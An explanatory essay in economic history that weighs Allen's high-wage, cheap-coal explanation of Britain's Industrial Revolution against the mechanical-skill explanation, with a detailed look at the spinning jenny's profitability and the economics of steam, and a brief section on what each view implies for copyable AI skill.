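# Why industrialization began in Britain: relative prices or skilled mechanics, and what each answer implies for AI

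## What happened in Britain, and what do the two explanations claim?

The Industrial Revolution was the change in British manufacturing between about 1760 and 1830, when machines took over work that people had done by hand in cottages and small workshops, and coal began to supply the power. It started in textiles, iron and steam, and by about 1840 it had reached continental Europe and the United States. Economic historians have long disagreed about why it started in Britain. One leading explanation is based on what labour, coal and machinery cost in Britain, and another on how many people there could build a working machine.

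Seven inventions recur in the argument:

- The spinning jenny (James Hargreaves, 1760s) let one person, turning a wheel by hand, spin many threads at once.
- The water frame (Richard Arkwright, patent of 1769) drew cotton out between rollers turning at different speeds, with a water wheel for power.
- The mule (Samuel Crompton, 1779) joined the rollers of the water frame to the moving carriage of the jenny and spun a finer thread.
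- Thomas Newcomen's engine (1712) pumped water out of mines by condensing steam in a cylinder, so that the pressure of the air pushed the piston down.
- James Watt's engine (patent of 1769) condensed the steam in a separate vessel, which kept the cylinder hot and saved a great deal of coal.
- Coke smelting (Abraham Darby, 1709) made iron from ore with coke, which is baked coal, in place of charcoal.
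- Puddling (Henry Cort, 1780s) turned brittle pig iron into workable wrought iron by stirring it, molten, in a coal-fired furnace.

The effect on cotton was enormous. Britain imported about 2.5 million pounds of raw cotton in 1750, and by 1800 its textile industry was using 52 million pounds a year.

### A slow takeoff

Britain had what economists call a takeoff, a lasting jump in its economy's growth rate, but it came late and built up gradually, without the national boom that cotton alone would suggest. Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted trend lines to yearly estimates of output per person going back to 1270. Their trend rises by 0.27 per cent a year from 1707 to 1822 and by 1.03 per cent a year after that. Income per head takes about 257 years to double at the earlier rate and about 68 at the later one. They picked the break years by eye, guided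 by the historical narrative, and then checked that neighbouring years fitted no better, so 1822 is best read as a rough marker.

The underlying series is a reconstruction. *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, 2020) explains that Broadberry and his co-workers estimated crop output by multiplying acreage by yield, used tax and trade records where they could, and assumed that housing and domestic service grew in step with population. The estimate for any single decade could be quite wrong, but a very different method gives the same pattern. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) uses wages and population, and finds that English productivity grew by about 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860.

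In *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2019) uses growth accounting to divide the period further. This method subtracts the contributions of capital and hours worked from output growth, and the remainder is growth in total factor productivity. Crafts gives capital a weight of 0.4 and labour 0.6 for these years. Between 1780 and 1800, capital grew by 1.50 per cent a year and hours by 1.02 per cent, which together account for 1.21 percentage points of annual output growth. Output grew by 1.48 per cent a year, leaving 0.27 points for total factor productivity.

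| Growth, % a year | Output | Output per hour worked | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1780 | 0.85 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 1.11 | 0.46 |

The figures for hours worked are the least certain part of this, as Crafts admits, and one rival series implies that output per hour fell between 1760 and 1800. But no plausible correction would restore the fast growth in the standard accounts of forty years ago, which counted workers rather than hours and had labour productivity growing by 1.3 per cent a year between 1801 and 1830. In current figures, output per worker rose by only about 16 per cent in the fifty years after 1770. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, asks people who draw lessons about artificial intelligence from this episode to use these figures.

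The gains were small because the new techniques touched only a small part of the economy. Steam was especially slow to have an effect. Crafts estimates that it added less than 0.02 percentage points to yearly productivity growth between 1760 and 1830.

Britain's wage record looks better when we account for population growth. The population grew by 1.13 per cent a year between 1770 and 1820, about three times the earlier rate. In the older economy, a one per cent increase in population went with wages about 0.7 per cent lower (an elasticity of about −0.7). By 1820 Britain had 35 per cent more people than that economy could have absorbed at constant wages, so real wages should have fallen by about a quarter, but they rose by about 12 per cent.

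### Dear labour and cheap coal

The economic historian Robert Allen starts from factor prices, which are what producers pay for inputs such as labour, capital and energy. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), which he summarised for the economics site VoxEU, he argues that success in world trade had given eighteenth-century Britain the highest wages in the world, and that its coalfields had the cheapest energy. Capital was also cheap. He calls this a high-wage economy, meaning that wages were high relative to the prices of capital and energy. Coal is essential to his argument because Amsterdam also paid its workers well.

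Prices of this kind determine whether a machine is worth buying. An owner can compare the wages it saves each year with its yearly cost, called the user cost of capital. This is the machine's price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which it loses value through wear. A £100 machine that loses a tenth of its value each year, with interest at 5 per cent, costs £15 a year. The owner can instead calculate the rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which the savings just repay the price, and compare it with what his money would earn elsewhere. Allen calculated the rate of return on the jenny and found that buying one was profitable in England but not in France.

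He thinks the ideas behind the famous machines were simple, and the expense lay in getting them to work. This development cost is worth paying only if enough customers will buy the result. The customers for labour-saving machines were in Britain, so people developed them there. Allen (2011), in *Why the industrial revolution was British*, therefore treats the country's wage and price structure as a key to why the machines were invented, and not just to why they spread.

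Critics have challenged Allen's assumption that high wages made English labour expensive for employers. Employers care about unit labour cost, which is the wage divided by what the worker produces, and this can be low even where wages are high. If English workers out-produced French workers by as much as they out-earned them, English labour was no more expensive per unit of output. The economic-history blogger Pseudoerasmus, in *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen’s theory of the Industrial Revolution*, complains that Allen raises this point and then mostly dismisses it.

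### Where the price argument came from

Induced innovation, the idea that an expensive input leads people to invent and adopt methods that use less of it, long predates Allen's work. John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a rise in an input's relative price itself prompts inventions that economise on that input. W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that firms want to cut total cost, and a pound saved on coal is worth as much as a pound saved on wages, so they have no reason to look for labour-saving devices in particular. Joel Mokyr, Allen's main opponent, still makes this objection.

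H. J. Habakkuk gave the idea its best-known historical example in 1962. Land in the early United States was fertile and plentiful, so people could earn a good living by farming, and factories had to pay enough to draw them away. American manufacturers therefore had more reason than British ones to replace workers with machines. Peter Temin replied that interest rates were also high in America, which made the machines expensive. This objection is weaker against Allen's argument, because he holds that capital and energy were cheaper in England than in France. Allen acknowledges his debt to Habakkuk and calls eighteenth-century Britain "the prequel" to nineteenth-century America.

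Crafts (2010), in *Explaining the First Industrial Revolution*, traces this line of argument and identifies the step that avoids Salter's objection, which Paul David took in 1975. Suppose two countries know the same techniques. Each picks whichever is cheapest at its own prices, so the country with expensive labour ends up with more machinery per worker. Both then improve their techniques by using them. Nobody is trying to save labour in particular, and the improvements save labour and capital in equal proportion. But if the machine-heavy technique has more room for improvement, the country that started with it pulls ahead, until its technique is the cheapest even at the other country's prices. Allen uses this to explain why British machines spread abroad when they did. Steam engines burned 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour in the early eighteenth century and 2 pounds in the middle of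 the nineteenth, by which time they were worth buying even where coal was expensive.

David's version also changes what counts as evidence. Mokyr cites Christine MacLeod's study of patents, in which only 21 per cent of inventions were meant to save labour, even at the end of the eighteenth century. Crafts answers that on David's account patents need not mention labour at all, because prices influence the choice of technique and the later improvements are neutral. That seems right, but it also makes the theory harder to refute.

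In Daron Acemoglu's models of the early 2000s, inventors try both to save on whatever is expensive and to serve whatever market is large. The first motive supports Allen's case, but the second complicates it, since a British inventor may have gone ahead simply because he had more potential customers, rather than because wages were high. Crafts would like Allen to separate the two effects.

### The people who could make it work

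Mokyr and his co-authors Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda explain Britain's early start by mechanical skill instead, meaning roughly the ability to make, fit, repair and improve machines. In the eighteenth century, the people with this skill were millwrights (who built mills and their gearing), clockmakers, toolmakers and founders. Most of it was tacit knowledge, which its holder cannot fully write down and a learner picks up by practising beside someone who has it. Mokyr (2021), in *‘The Holy Land of Industrialism’*, estimates that the people who mattered made up perhaps 2 per cent of the labour force, and argues that Britain had far more of them than its rivals, and better ones.

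In his account, Britain's advantage was having people who could get an invention, their own or a foreigner's, to run at a profit. Chlorine bleaching, for example, was a French discovery that British chemists turned into an industrial product over some fourteen years. He does not claim that the British had most of the ideas. By one count he cites, they made about 44 per cent of the major inventions between 1750 and 1825.

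This thesis is narrower than the one in Mokyr's 2009 book, *The Enlightened Economy*, which credits Enlightenment science and better institutions as well as craftsmen. By 2021 he was saying that science does little to explain why Britain led, because it was shared across Europe. The narrower thesis is also easier to test. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) compared the counties of England and found that industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skills high. This counts against Allen's explanation if the same causes explain differences between counties and differences between countries.

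Allen writes that skills were necessary, but says the high-wage economy produced them by creating demand for trained people and giving parents the money to pay for apprenticeships. He and Mokyr therefore disagree about the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits output so that adding more of the other inputs does little. If Allen is right, sending English mechanics to France in 1780 would have done little, since the machines would still have lost money there. Mokyr's explanation implies that high wages would have made little difference in France because too few people there could have built the machines.

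### Three questions, and three stages in the life of a machine

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three questions as one: why industrialization began in Britain rather than France, why it began in the eighteenth century rather than earlier, and why the economy grew at the pace it did.

Both explanations address why industrialization began in Britain rather than France, but they are less good at explaining when it began. Allen grants that the supply of inventors may explain why the Industrial Revolution came in 1800 rather than 1400, and Crafts calculates from Allen's own data that a jenny would have been profitable in England from about 1650, a century before Hargreaves built one. Mokyr can point to a long improvement in craft skill (the real price of English watches fell by 1.3 per cent a year between 1685 and 1810), but such a slow improvement doesn't explain why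 industrialization began in a particular decade either. Neither explanation predicts a pace of 0.27 per cent a year, though the low figure fits their shared view that a working prototype is a small part of the job.

Invention is also different from adoption, the decision to buy and use a machine that already exists. An English exile in French service smuggled a jenny into France in 1771, so the French knew about the device. But by the late 1780s France had about 900 jennies, while England had over 20,000.

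Crafts divides invention more finely, into the idea, the development that makes it commercially usable, and the long run of small improvements afterwards. Allen says that prices drive "macro-inventions" and have little to do with the direction of "micro-inventions". Mokyr says nearly the reverse, but this is because Allen counts development as part of the macro-invention and Mokyr counts it as part of the micro-invention. When they use the same definitions, their main disagreement is about whether development happened in Britain because Britain was where it would be profitable or because Britain was where people could do it. Crafts thinks both could be true and that the two accounts may be complementary.

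### What the choice means for AI

Copyable AI skill is skilled work done by software, which can run in as many copies as the available computers can handle. Eighteenth-century Britain had nothing like it. A millwright taught his trade to a few apprentices over several years, and a country that wanted more millwrights had to train them or lure them from abroad.

If a shortage of skilled people limited industrialization, software that can be copied would remove that limit directly, to the extent that it can do what the mechanics did. If relative prices were the limit, the same software would affect industrialization only by changing prices. It could make machines cheaper to develop and buy, so that more of them would be worth buying, but it could also lower the wages that a machine saves, so that fewer would be. We can't tell from the British case which effect would be larger.

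## How could dear labour make a machine pay in Britain and not in France?

Allen's claim that the jenny paid in England and not in France rests on a calculation for one kind of buyer, a village woman who spun cotton at home and was paid by the amount she produced. In *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, Allen (2007) examines whether she would have been better off buying a jenny with 24 spindles or keeping her wheel.

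A spinner using a wheel fixed one end of a loose strand of cotton, called a roving, to a spindle. She drew the strand out with her left hand to thin it, let the turning spindle twist it, and wound the finished yarn onto the spindle. The jenny repeated these movements on a whole row of spindles driven by one hand-turned wheel, with a sliding bar whose clamps gripped the rovings and drew them out together. Hargreaves, an illiterate hand-loom weaver, needed a few years to get the dimensions and the order of movements right. A finished jenny was much easier to copy, and French workmen copied a smuggled one, so the puzzle is why so few French spinners used the machine.

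### Seventy times the capital

A spinning wheel cost about a shilling, and Allen estimates that a 24-spindle jenny cost about 70 shillings. One woman worked either machine, so the jenny raised the capital per spinner about seventyfold.

Robert Allen first argues that the jenny was worth most where a day's labour was expensive compared with a year's use of a machine, because it saved labour by using a lot more capital. If it had reduced the need for labour and capital in the same proportion, it would have lowered costs by the same percentage everywhere, and French spinners would have had as much reason to buy it as English ones.

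The second step is to compare the wage with the user cost of capital in the two countries. Allen estimates the price of capital goods by averaging a building labourer's wage with the prices of iron, bricks and softwood, and he allows 5 per cent a year for wear. The wage relative to this cost was about the same in England and France at the end of the Middle Ages. After 1600 it rose in England and fell in France. When the eighteenth-century gap was at its widest, the ratio was nearly two and a half times as high in England as in France (1.9 against 0.8, with England in 1600 set at 1). The wages are those of male building labourers in southern England and Strasbourg, so the comparison describes the two economies in general and does not directly measure the wages of women who spun.

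Seventy is probably too high. The overseers of the poor at Worsley and Swinton in Lancashire bought two jennies for paupers in the 1770s, at 34 and 36 shillings, and a family in the west of the county paid 2 shillings each for its cotton wheels. At those prices a jenny cost 17 or 18 times as much as a wheel. That is still a large increase in capital per spinner, so the direction of Allen's argument still holds.

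### The return on a jenny

To find out whether a jenny paid, Allen compares its price with the wages it saved over its life:

J = the sum, over years t = 1 to n, of (w × ΔL − m) / (1 + r)^t

ΔL = Y × D × (1 − 1/P)

ΔL is the number of full days of labour that the jenny saves in a year, and r is the rate of return, which is the unknown. Dividing by (1 + r)^t makes savings in later years count for less. The other letters, with his values for the most likely case, are these:

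| | Meaning | England | France | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | price of a 24-spindle jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous | half the price of a workshop jenny |
| w | a spinner's wage for a full day | 6.25 pence | 9 sous | Arthur Young's travels, late 1780s |
| Y | days worked in a year | 250 | 250 | Allen's standard figure for labourers |
| D | share of a full day given to spinning | 0.4 | 0.4 | English writers of the time |
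| P | output per hour, jenny relative to wheel | 3 | 3 | English spinners' earnings |
| m | extra maintenance a year | 84 pence | 280 sous | 10 per cent of the price |
| n | life of the jenny in years | 10 | 10 | wear, and the speed of improvement |

Allen says that several of these values are informed guesses. The maintenance rate comes from a small hand-operated spinning machine that the Indian government promoted for village women in the 1950s. The estimate of how long a jenny lasted is based partly on the same machine.

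A woman who spins for two-fifths of a full day, 250 days a year, does the equivalent of 100 full days' work. With a jenny that triples her hourly output, she can spin the same amount in 33.3 days, saving 66.7. In England, where a day's work was worth 6.25 pence, that saved 417 pence a year. Maintenance cost 84 pence a year, leaving 333. The jenny cost 840 pence and lasted ten years, so the return was 38 per cent.

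In France, 66.7 days of labour at 9 sous a day were worth 600 sous, of which 320 remained after maintenance. On a machine that cost 2,800 sous, that was a return of only 2.5 per cent. Other investments paid about 15 per cent, so the jenny was a poor purchase in France, though a very good one in England. An English jenny cost 134 days of a spinner's wages, and a French one cost 311.

Allen estimates a return of −5.2 per cent for India, so the savings never repaid the jenny's price. The evidence for this estimate is much weaker than for the other two. He had no Indian price for a jenny, so he scaled the English one by an index of capital prices, and he assumed that women earned half as much as men. His earliest comparison of Indian and European capital prices comes from one city, Pune, in 1819. A jenny would plausibly have lost money in Bengal, where labour was very cheap, but the figure of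 −5.2 per cent is a conjecture.

Allen also varies the two most doubtful values. He assumes that the jenny doubles, triples or quadruples output and that the spinner works 30, 40 or 50 per cent of a full day. Returns then range from 12 to 59 per cent in England and from −22 to 15 per cent in France, where they reach the 15 per cent benchmark only in the most favourable case.

Allen's result depends heavily on how much of the day women spun. With output tripled, his formula gives a return of 15 per cent to an English spinner who works about 24 per cent of full time, and to a French one who works about 56 per cent. His contrast between the two countries therefore holds only if most French women spun for no more than a little over half the day. His evidence that spinners worked 40 per cent of full time is mainly English. It includes Sir Frederick Eden's remark in 1797 that a woman with a family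 could spin two and a half pounds a week, while one without could spin a pound a day. Humphries and Schneider, in *Losing the Thread*, a study of spinners' pay and working lives, cite archival records in which the output of married and unmarried women differed by no more than 10 per cent. They think many spinners worked full days when they had fibre to spin and didn't spin at all when they had none. By Allen's method, a French woman who spun full time would have earned a return of about 42 per cent on a jenny.

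### Was it the wage, or the machine?

In Allen's figures for the jenny, the difference in machine prices explains more of the result than the difference in wages, although he presents it as an effect of expensive labour. Young equated 6.25 pence with 12.5 sous, or two sous to the penny. At that rate the English jenny cost 1,680 sous, and the French one, at 2,800, cost two-thirds more. The English wage was only about 39 per cent higher than the French wage.

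If a French spinner on 9 sous a day could have bought a jenny at the English price, with maintenance at 10 per cent of that price, she would have earned a return of about 22 per cent, enough to justify the purchase. With an English wage and the French price, she would have earned just under 15 per cent.

This is consistent with Allen's argument, which was always about wages relative to the price of capital. But it raises the question of why a wooden machine cost so much more in France. Materials may have been more expensive, or a lack of mechanical skill may have raised the price because few people knew how to make the machine. Allen has only one price for each country, taken from different historians, which isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

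Allen's French price for the jenny may also be too high. He found prices only for workshop jennies with 60 to 80 spindles, which cost 280 livres in France (a livre was 20 sous). He halved this for a machine with 24 spindles because he assumed that a small jenny would cost more per spindle. At the same price per spindle, it would have cost about 96 livres rather than 140. That is just below the cut-off of about 100 livres, under which a French spinner would have earned at least 15 per cent on the machine. The Lancashire paupers' jennies cost even less per spindle than a large one.

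### Who bought jennies, and what that means for invention

Britain had about 20,000 jennies according to a 1788 count, and France had 900 according to a figure for 1790. Nearly all the French machines were in state-supported factories. The French cotton industry was smaller, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap, since it imported 11 million pounds of raw cotton in 1786 and the British industry imported 18 million. The French government was also trying to spread the machine, so a lack of official encouragement doesn't explain the gap either.

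The British count is probably too high. It comes from Patrick Colquhoun, a merchant who was lobbying for the makers of calico and muslin, so he had reason to make their industry look large. Richard Arkwright, who knew Lancashire better, estimated 8,000 jennies in 1784, while a French estimate of 1781 gives more than 1,200 for France. Even on these estimates, Britain had more than six times as many.

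Allen argues that the low French take-up also explains why nobody in France invented the jenny, since a machine with so few customers would not have justified even its modest development cost. He points to Vaucanson's automatic loom and Cugnot's steam tractor, which the French state financed but nobody put to commercial use. High wages alone were not enough. The Dutch were well paid but had no cotton industry, so there was no market for a cotton-spinning machine.

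In the journal version of the paper, Allen still concluded that neither the French nor the Indians would have found it profitable to mechanise cotton, whatever their institutions or culture. If the jenny could have made money in France, his argument about invention fails along with his argument about adoption.

### The idle jenny

Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, use Allen's prices and wages and conclude that the jenny would have paid in both Britain and France. They object that his formula counts only the labour saved in making the same amount of yarn. On that assumption, a woman who used to spin 100 days a year would spin for 33 and leave the jenny idle for the other 332. They argue that she would surely spin more, hire somebody to work the machine, or rent it out. Allen himself writes that spinners "bought jennies to increase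 their production and thus their earnings".

They therefore keep her hours fixed at 100 full days, let her output triple, and value the extra yarn at the wages for spinning it on a wheel. The yearly gain before maintenance becomes w × Y × D × (P − 1), which is P times the saving in Allen's formula. In the central case, the gain is 1,250 pence in England and 1,800 sous in France, and the returns rise to 138.8 and 53.5 per cent.

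| Output relative to wheel (P) | Share of full day (D) | England, output fixed | France, output fixed | England, hours fixed | France, hours fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 12.3% | −21.7% | 44.6% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 24.0% | −8.2% | 63.9% | 17.9% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 38.0% | 2.5% | 138.8% | 53.5% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 51.2% | 10.7% | 176.0% | 70.0% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 59.2% | 15.3% | 269.0% | 110.2% |

With hours fixed, the return on a jenny in France falls below 15 per cent only when the machine doubles output and the woman spins for less than 40 per cent of a full day. Gragnolati and colleagues conclude that relative prices cannot explain why the jenny spread in Britain and not in France.

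Their own calculation favours the jenny in one respect. It holds the price of spinning at its old level for ten years, on the grounds that a lower price would have put the spinning wheels out of business. In Lancashire that did happen, and by 1780 women with 24-spindle jennies were petitioning about the threat to their earnings from larger machines in workshops. If the payment per pound fell, the gain from a jenny fell with it. In the central case, a French spinner would still have earned a 15 per cent return as long as the payment stayed above about 47 per cent of its old level, while an English spinner could have tolerated a fall to about 20 per cent. England's larger margin supports Allen a little, but France had few jennies to push the price down.

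### Allen's reply

In his reply, *The Spinning Jenny* (2011), Allen assumes that a spinner produced 100 pounds of yarn a year on the wheel, at a pound a day, and still produced 100 pounds a year with the jenny. His critics assume that she produced 300 with the jenny. Allen grants that returns would then be higher in both countries, because the cost of the machine would be spread over three times as much yarn, but observes that they would still be much higher in England.

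That last point is true but doesn't help Allen much. A French spinner deciding whether to buy a jenny had no reason to care what an Englishwoman would earn on hers. She would compare the jenny's 53.5 per cent return with the 15 per cent she might get elsewhere, and buy it. So Allen also has to argue that she would not have spun 300 pounds. In a reply quoted by Humphries and Schneider, he thinks spinners had "a target level of consumption and adjusted their work year to achieve it". On this view, a more productive machine gave them more free time and about the same income.

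This is hard to believe of people as poor as most spinners were. Humphries and Schneider cite plenty of contemporary evidence that poor and underemployed women valued spinning as a source of income, and since masters paid by the piece, a woman who spun more earned more. Both sides in the pamphlet war that followed the Lancashire machine riots of 1779 agreed that women with small jennies earned more than women with wheels, though their estimates of the difference ranged from 20 to 400 per cent. Allen's own value for P depends on reports of this kind, because he infers from the higher weekly earnings of women who used the jenny that it tripled output.

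A better defence of Allen starts from the work done before and after spinning. Someone had to clean the cotton, card it (comb it between wire brushes), make it into rovings, and reel the finished yarn. Allen estimates that this work took 1.067 days a pound, and the jenny did not shorten it. At that rate, 300 pounds of yarn would need 320 days of preparation and reeling on top of the 100 days of spinning, far more than one woman could do in a year.

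Another version of the calculation holds her total working time constant. On the wheel, 100 pounds took her about 207 days. With the jenny, each pound took 1.4 days instead of 2.067, so in the same 207 days she could spin about 148 pounds, well short of 300. If the extra yarn sold for what the labour to spin it on the wheel would have cost, the return on a jenny was about 63 per cent in England and 17 per cent in France. The jenny would then have been plainly worth buying in England but only marginally so in France, where many women might sensibly have decided against buying one.

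The French figure depends heavily on the time spent on preparation. John Holker, a Lancashire exile who became a French inspector of manufactures, wrote in 1755 that Lancashire had one woman carding and roving for every three who spun. At his ratio, the same calculation gives a French return of about 31 per cent. The fixed-output assumption therefore exaggerates Allen's contrast considerably, and Allen's critics' figure of 53.5 per cent exaggerates the French return. The jenny was more attractive in England in all these calculations, but it was probably profitable in France too. All the figures also assume Allen's wage for spinners, which other historians dispute.

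### How much yarn could she sell?

In a follow-up, *The Spinning Jenny and the Guillotine*, Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese offer their own explanation, which drops the assumption that a spinner could sell whatever she made. A jenny had to be paid for in advance, so it was worthwhile only for a spinner with enough work. They estimate that an English spinner needed to spin about 32 pounds of yarn a year to earn a 15 per cent return on a jenny, and a French spinner about 74. They also estimate that in 1766–67 the average English cotton spinner was producing about 74 pounds and the average French one only 24.

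They trace this to incomes. In England in 1759, 51 per cent of people lived in households that could afford more than a basic respectable standard of living. In France in 1788, it was 22 per cent. Cotton was one of the first extras people bought, so England had more customers for it. This explanation also fits the timing better than relative prices, which would have made the jenny profitable a century too early. As cotton sales grew, a jenny would have become profitable around 1740 in England and after 1790 in France.

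The weak point in Gragnolati and colleagues' argument is their estimate of how much work each spinner did. They divide a country's raw cotton imports by its number of cotton spinners, which they assume to be 1 per cent of the population in both countries. France used far less cotton per head, so this method gives each French spinner far less work. But France could instead have had a smaller share of its population spinning cotton, with each woman as busy as her English counterpart. They have no evidence on how much individual French women spun, which would settle the question.

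Relative prices also remain important under their thresholds. A French spinner needed more than twice as much work as an English one before a jenny was worth buying, entirely because the machine cost more days' wages in France.

### Fine yarn and coarse yarn

All of these calculations treat cotton yarn as a single product, but the textile historian John Styles distinguishes yarn for warp (the lengthwise threads in cloth) from yarn for weft (the crosswise threads). British "cottons" normally had a linen warp and a cotton weft until the 1770s, when yarn from Arkwright's machines made all-cotton British calico possible. The jenny spun only weft, and Styles argues that Hargreaves designed it to solve a particular local problem.

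Weavers around Blackburn, where Hargreaves lived, made a plain cloth that was half cotton and half linen, for printing in London. When raw cotton became more expensive in the middle of the century, makers of this cloth could not use more linen, as makers of checks and stripes could, because linen took dye badly and the printed pattern would have come out speckled. In about 1750, manufacturers also began giving weavers a linen warp and raw cotton, and paying one price for the finished piece. The weaver now had to get the cotton spun, in a district where Yorkshire worsted manufacturers were competing for the same spinners, so he needed a way to spin it within his own household. The first jenny had eight spindles, suited children better than adults, and did not require the trained fingers that hand spinning did.

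On this view, Allen is right that pressure on spinning labour prompted the invention, but the pressure came from making one kind of cloth in one part of Lancashire and would have existed whether or not wages were high in Britain as a whole. The weaver received a single payment, which didn't include a separate wage for spinning.

Yarn quality may also explain the French response. Badly prepared cotton broke on a jenny. Lancashire spinners mostly used long-fibred cotton from the Americas, which made up 82 per cent of their supply in the mid-1760s. They already washed it with soap, carded it with expensive, even-toothed cards, and spun it into rovings before the final spinning. Much of the cotton used in Normandy came from the eastern Mediterranean and had short, brittle fibres. Spinners there carded it roughly and spun it without first making rovings. To use a jenny, they would have had to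 adopt the whole English method of preparation, and coarse yarn sold for too little to cover the cost.

Holker's son, who had brought the jenny to France and was supplying it to manufacturers, wrote in 1777 that it was worth using only for fine cotton. According to a French report of 1793, jennies had been profitable only for yarn between counts 15 and 24. The count measures fineness as the number of 840-yard lengths in a pound. Mediterranean cotton spun on a hand wheel reached 16 at best, and most of it was coarser.

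If this is right, P is the questionable number in Allen's French calculation. He took it from English women working with well-made rovings and applied it unchanged to France. For much of the yarn spun in Normandy, the extra preparation would have used up a good part of the time the jenny saved, so the return could have been poor at almost any wage. French manufacturers who spun fine yarn for cotton velvet did use jennies, in workshops. At Noyon in Picardy, forty jennies were handed out in the 1780s to spin yarn for coarse cloth, but only six were still in use by 1789.

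## Did cheap coal matter as a source of power or as a training ground for metalworkers?

Women turned the spinning jenny by hand, so the price of coal did not affect whether it was profitable. Allen's explanation of the steam engine and the coke furnace does depend on cheap coal, because both burned a great deal of it. Mokyr, Kelly and Ó Gráda also think coal mattered, but mainly because centuries of heating metal with it had made people in Britain very good at metalworking.

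### How much energy a day's wage bought

In his lecture *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, Allen (2010) compares energy prices in several cities in the early eighteenth century. People burned coal in London and peat in Amsterdam, so he converts each fuel into British thermal units (BTU), a measure of heat. Energy was cheapest in Newcastle, which was on a coalfield, and most expensive in Beijing, with Paris close behind. London and Amsterdam were in between.

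Allen then compares the price of labour with the price of energy by dividing a building labourer's wage by the price of a million BTU, roughly the heat in 80 pounds of coal. Our World in Data's *Wages relative to the price of energy* (2018) reproduces this measure. According to CORE Econ's *Application*, an economics textbook section that reads the values off Allen's chart, a day's wage bought just under 5 million BTU in Newcastle, between 1.5 and 2 million in London and Amsterdam, less than 1 million in Paris, and less than half a million in Beijing.

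Coal from Newcastle cost about as much to ship to Amsterdam as to London, so a London manufacturer had little more reason than a Dutch one to replace workers with coal-burning machinery. Allen's price argument for coal therefore applies to the coalfields rather than to Britain as a whole. He also says that cheap coal contributed more than high wages to Newcastle's figure, so doubts about British wages weaken this part of his case less.

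### Why early engines stayed at the pithead

Newcomen's engine cooled its cylinder with cold water at every stroke and then had to reheat it. In 1727 an engine of this kind burned 44 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, the work done at one horsepower for an hour. A labourer can do about that much in a hard day, so his daily wage is a rough standard for judging the fuel bill. The table applies the early eighteenth-century prices to that engine and to the highly efficient pumping engines of 1847, which burned 3 pounds per horsepower-hour.

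| City | Million BTU bought by a day's wage | Fuel per horsepower-hour, 1727 engine | Fuel per horsepower-hour, 1847 engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcastle | just under 5 | about 11% of a day's wage | about 0.8% |
| London, Amsterdam | 1.5 to 2 | 28 to 37% | 1.9 to 2.5% |
| Paris | below 1 | over 55% | over 3.7% |
| Beijing | below 0.5 | over 110% | over 7.5% |

At Beijing's prices, the fuel for a Newcomen engine would have cost more than paying a man to do the same work. Even at London's prices, the fuel bill discouraged owners from using the engine, because horses could pump more cheaply than men and the engine also had to be bought and maintained.

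At a colliery, the fuel cost even less than the Newcastle figure suggests. The engineer John Desaguliers wrote in 1744 that engines there ran on "the Refuse of the Coals, which would not otherwise be sold". Coal mining also created demand for the engine, which was used mainly to drain mines, and Britain had the largest mining industry in Europe. Italian, German and French scientists had done much of the work on air pressure that made the engine possible, but Allen argues in his book that it was developed in Britain because only the British coal industry offered enough demand for drainage, and enough nearly free fuel, to repay the cost of developing it. Supporters of the skill explanation answer that Newcomen got his pump valves right only with help from Birmingham's metalworkers.

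John Smeaton, James Watt, Richard Trevithick, Arthur Woolf and many engineers in Cornwall then reduced the engine's coal consumption. The owner of an 1847 engine could pay almost fifteen times as much for coal as the owner of a 1727 engine and still have the same fuel bill. In Allen's account, this improvement made the engine worth buying abroad. British engineers saved coal even though it was cheap at home, and so removed the advantage the engine had given Britain. The historian David Landes, whom Allen cites, dates continental industry's catch-up with Britain to the years between 1850 and 1873.

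Cornwall's tin and copper mines had no coal nearby and brought it in by sea, so Cornish engineers had a particular reason to save fuel. This complicates the idea that engineers saved coal without regard to its price. Some of the improvements that made steam engines useful abroad may have come from a part of Britain where energy was expensive.

### Cotton ran on water

Most early textile machinery did not use steam. Kelly and colleagues, in the 2020 version of their study, cite an estimate that water supplied 70 per cent of Britain's industrial power in 1800 and coal 20 per cent. Coal overtook water only around 1830. Steam-powered machinery spun at most a quarter of Lancashire's cotton in 1800, and weavers worked almost entirely by hand until the 1820s.

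A water wheel cost about a quarter as much per horsepower to install as a steam engine. It needed no fuel, and its owner paid no royalty to Watt's firm. The new iron wheels lasted for decades, while steam engines lasted for years. Steam engines also ran too unevenly for spinning until 1788, when Watt fitted them with a governor to regulate their speed. Mill owners turned to steam in the early nineteenth century, as engines became more reliable and good river sites became scarce.

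Ironmasters used steam engines to blow air into coke furnaces, but for many years they relied more on water power. The historian Charles Hyde concluded that Britain would have had a substantial coke-smelting industry by 1790 even without steam engines.

These figures make it hard to argue that cheap coal power started the mechanisation of cotton. Allen can accept that and still keep his account of the spinning jenny, which depends on wages and the price of capital. But the energy half of his argument then applies to fewer kinds of machines than the phrase "high wages and cheap energy" suggests.

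### Coal as heat

British manufacturers used coal for heat long before they used it for power. Smiths burned it in their forges in the Middle Ages. As London grew, the price of firewood and charcoal rose, and by 1580 charcoal cost twice as much as coal for the same amount of heat. Allen argues that this price difference led people to redesign their equipment to burn coal.

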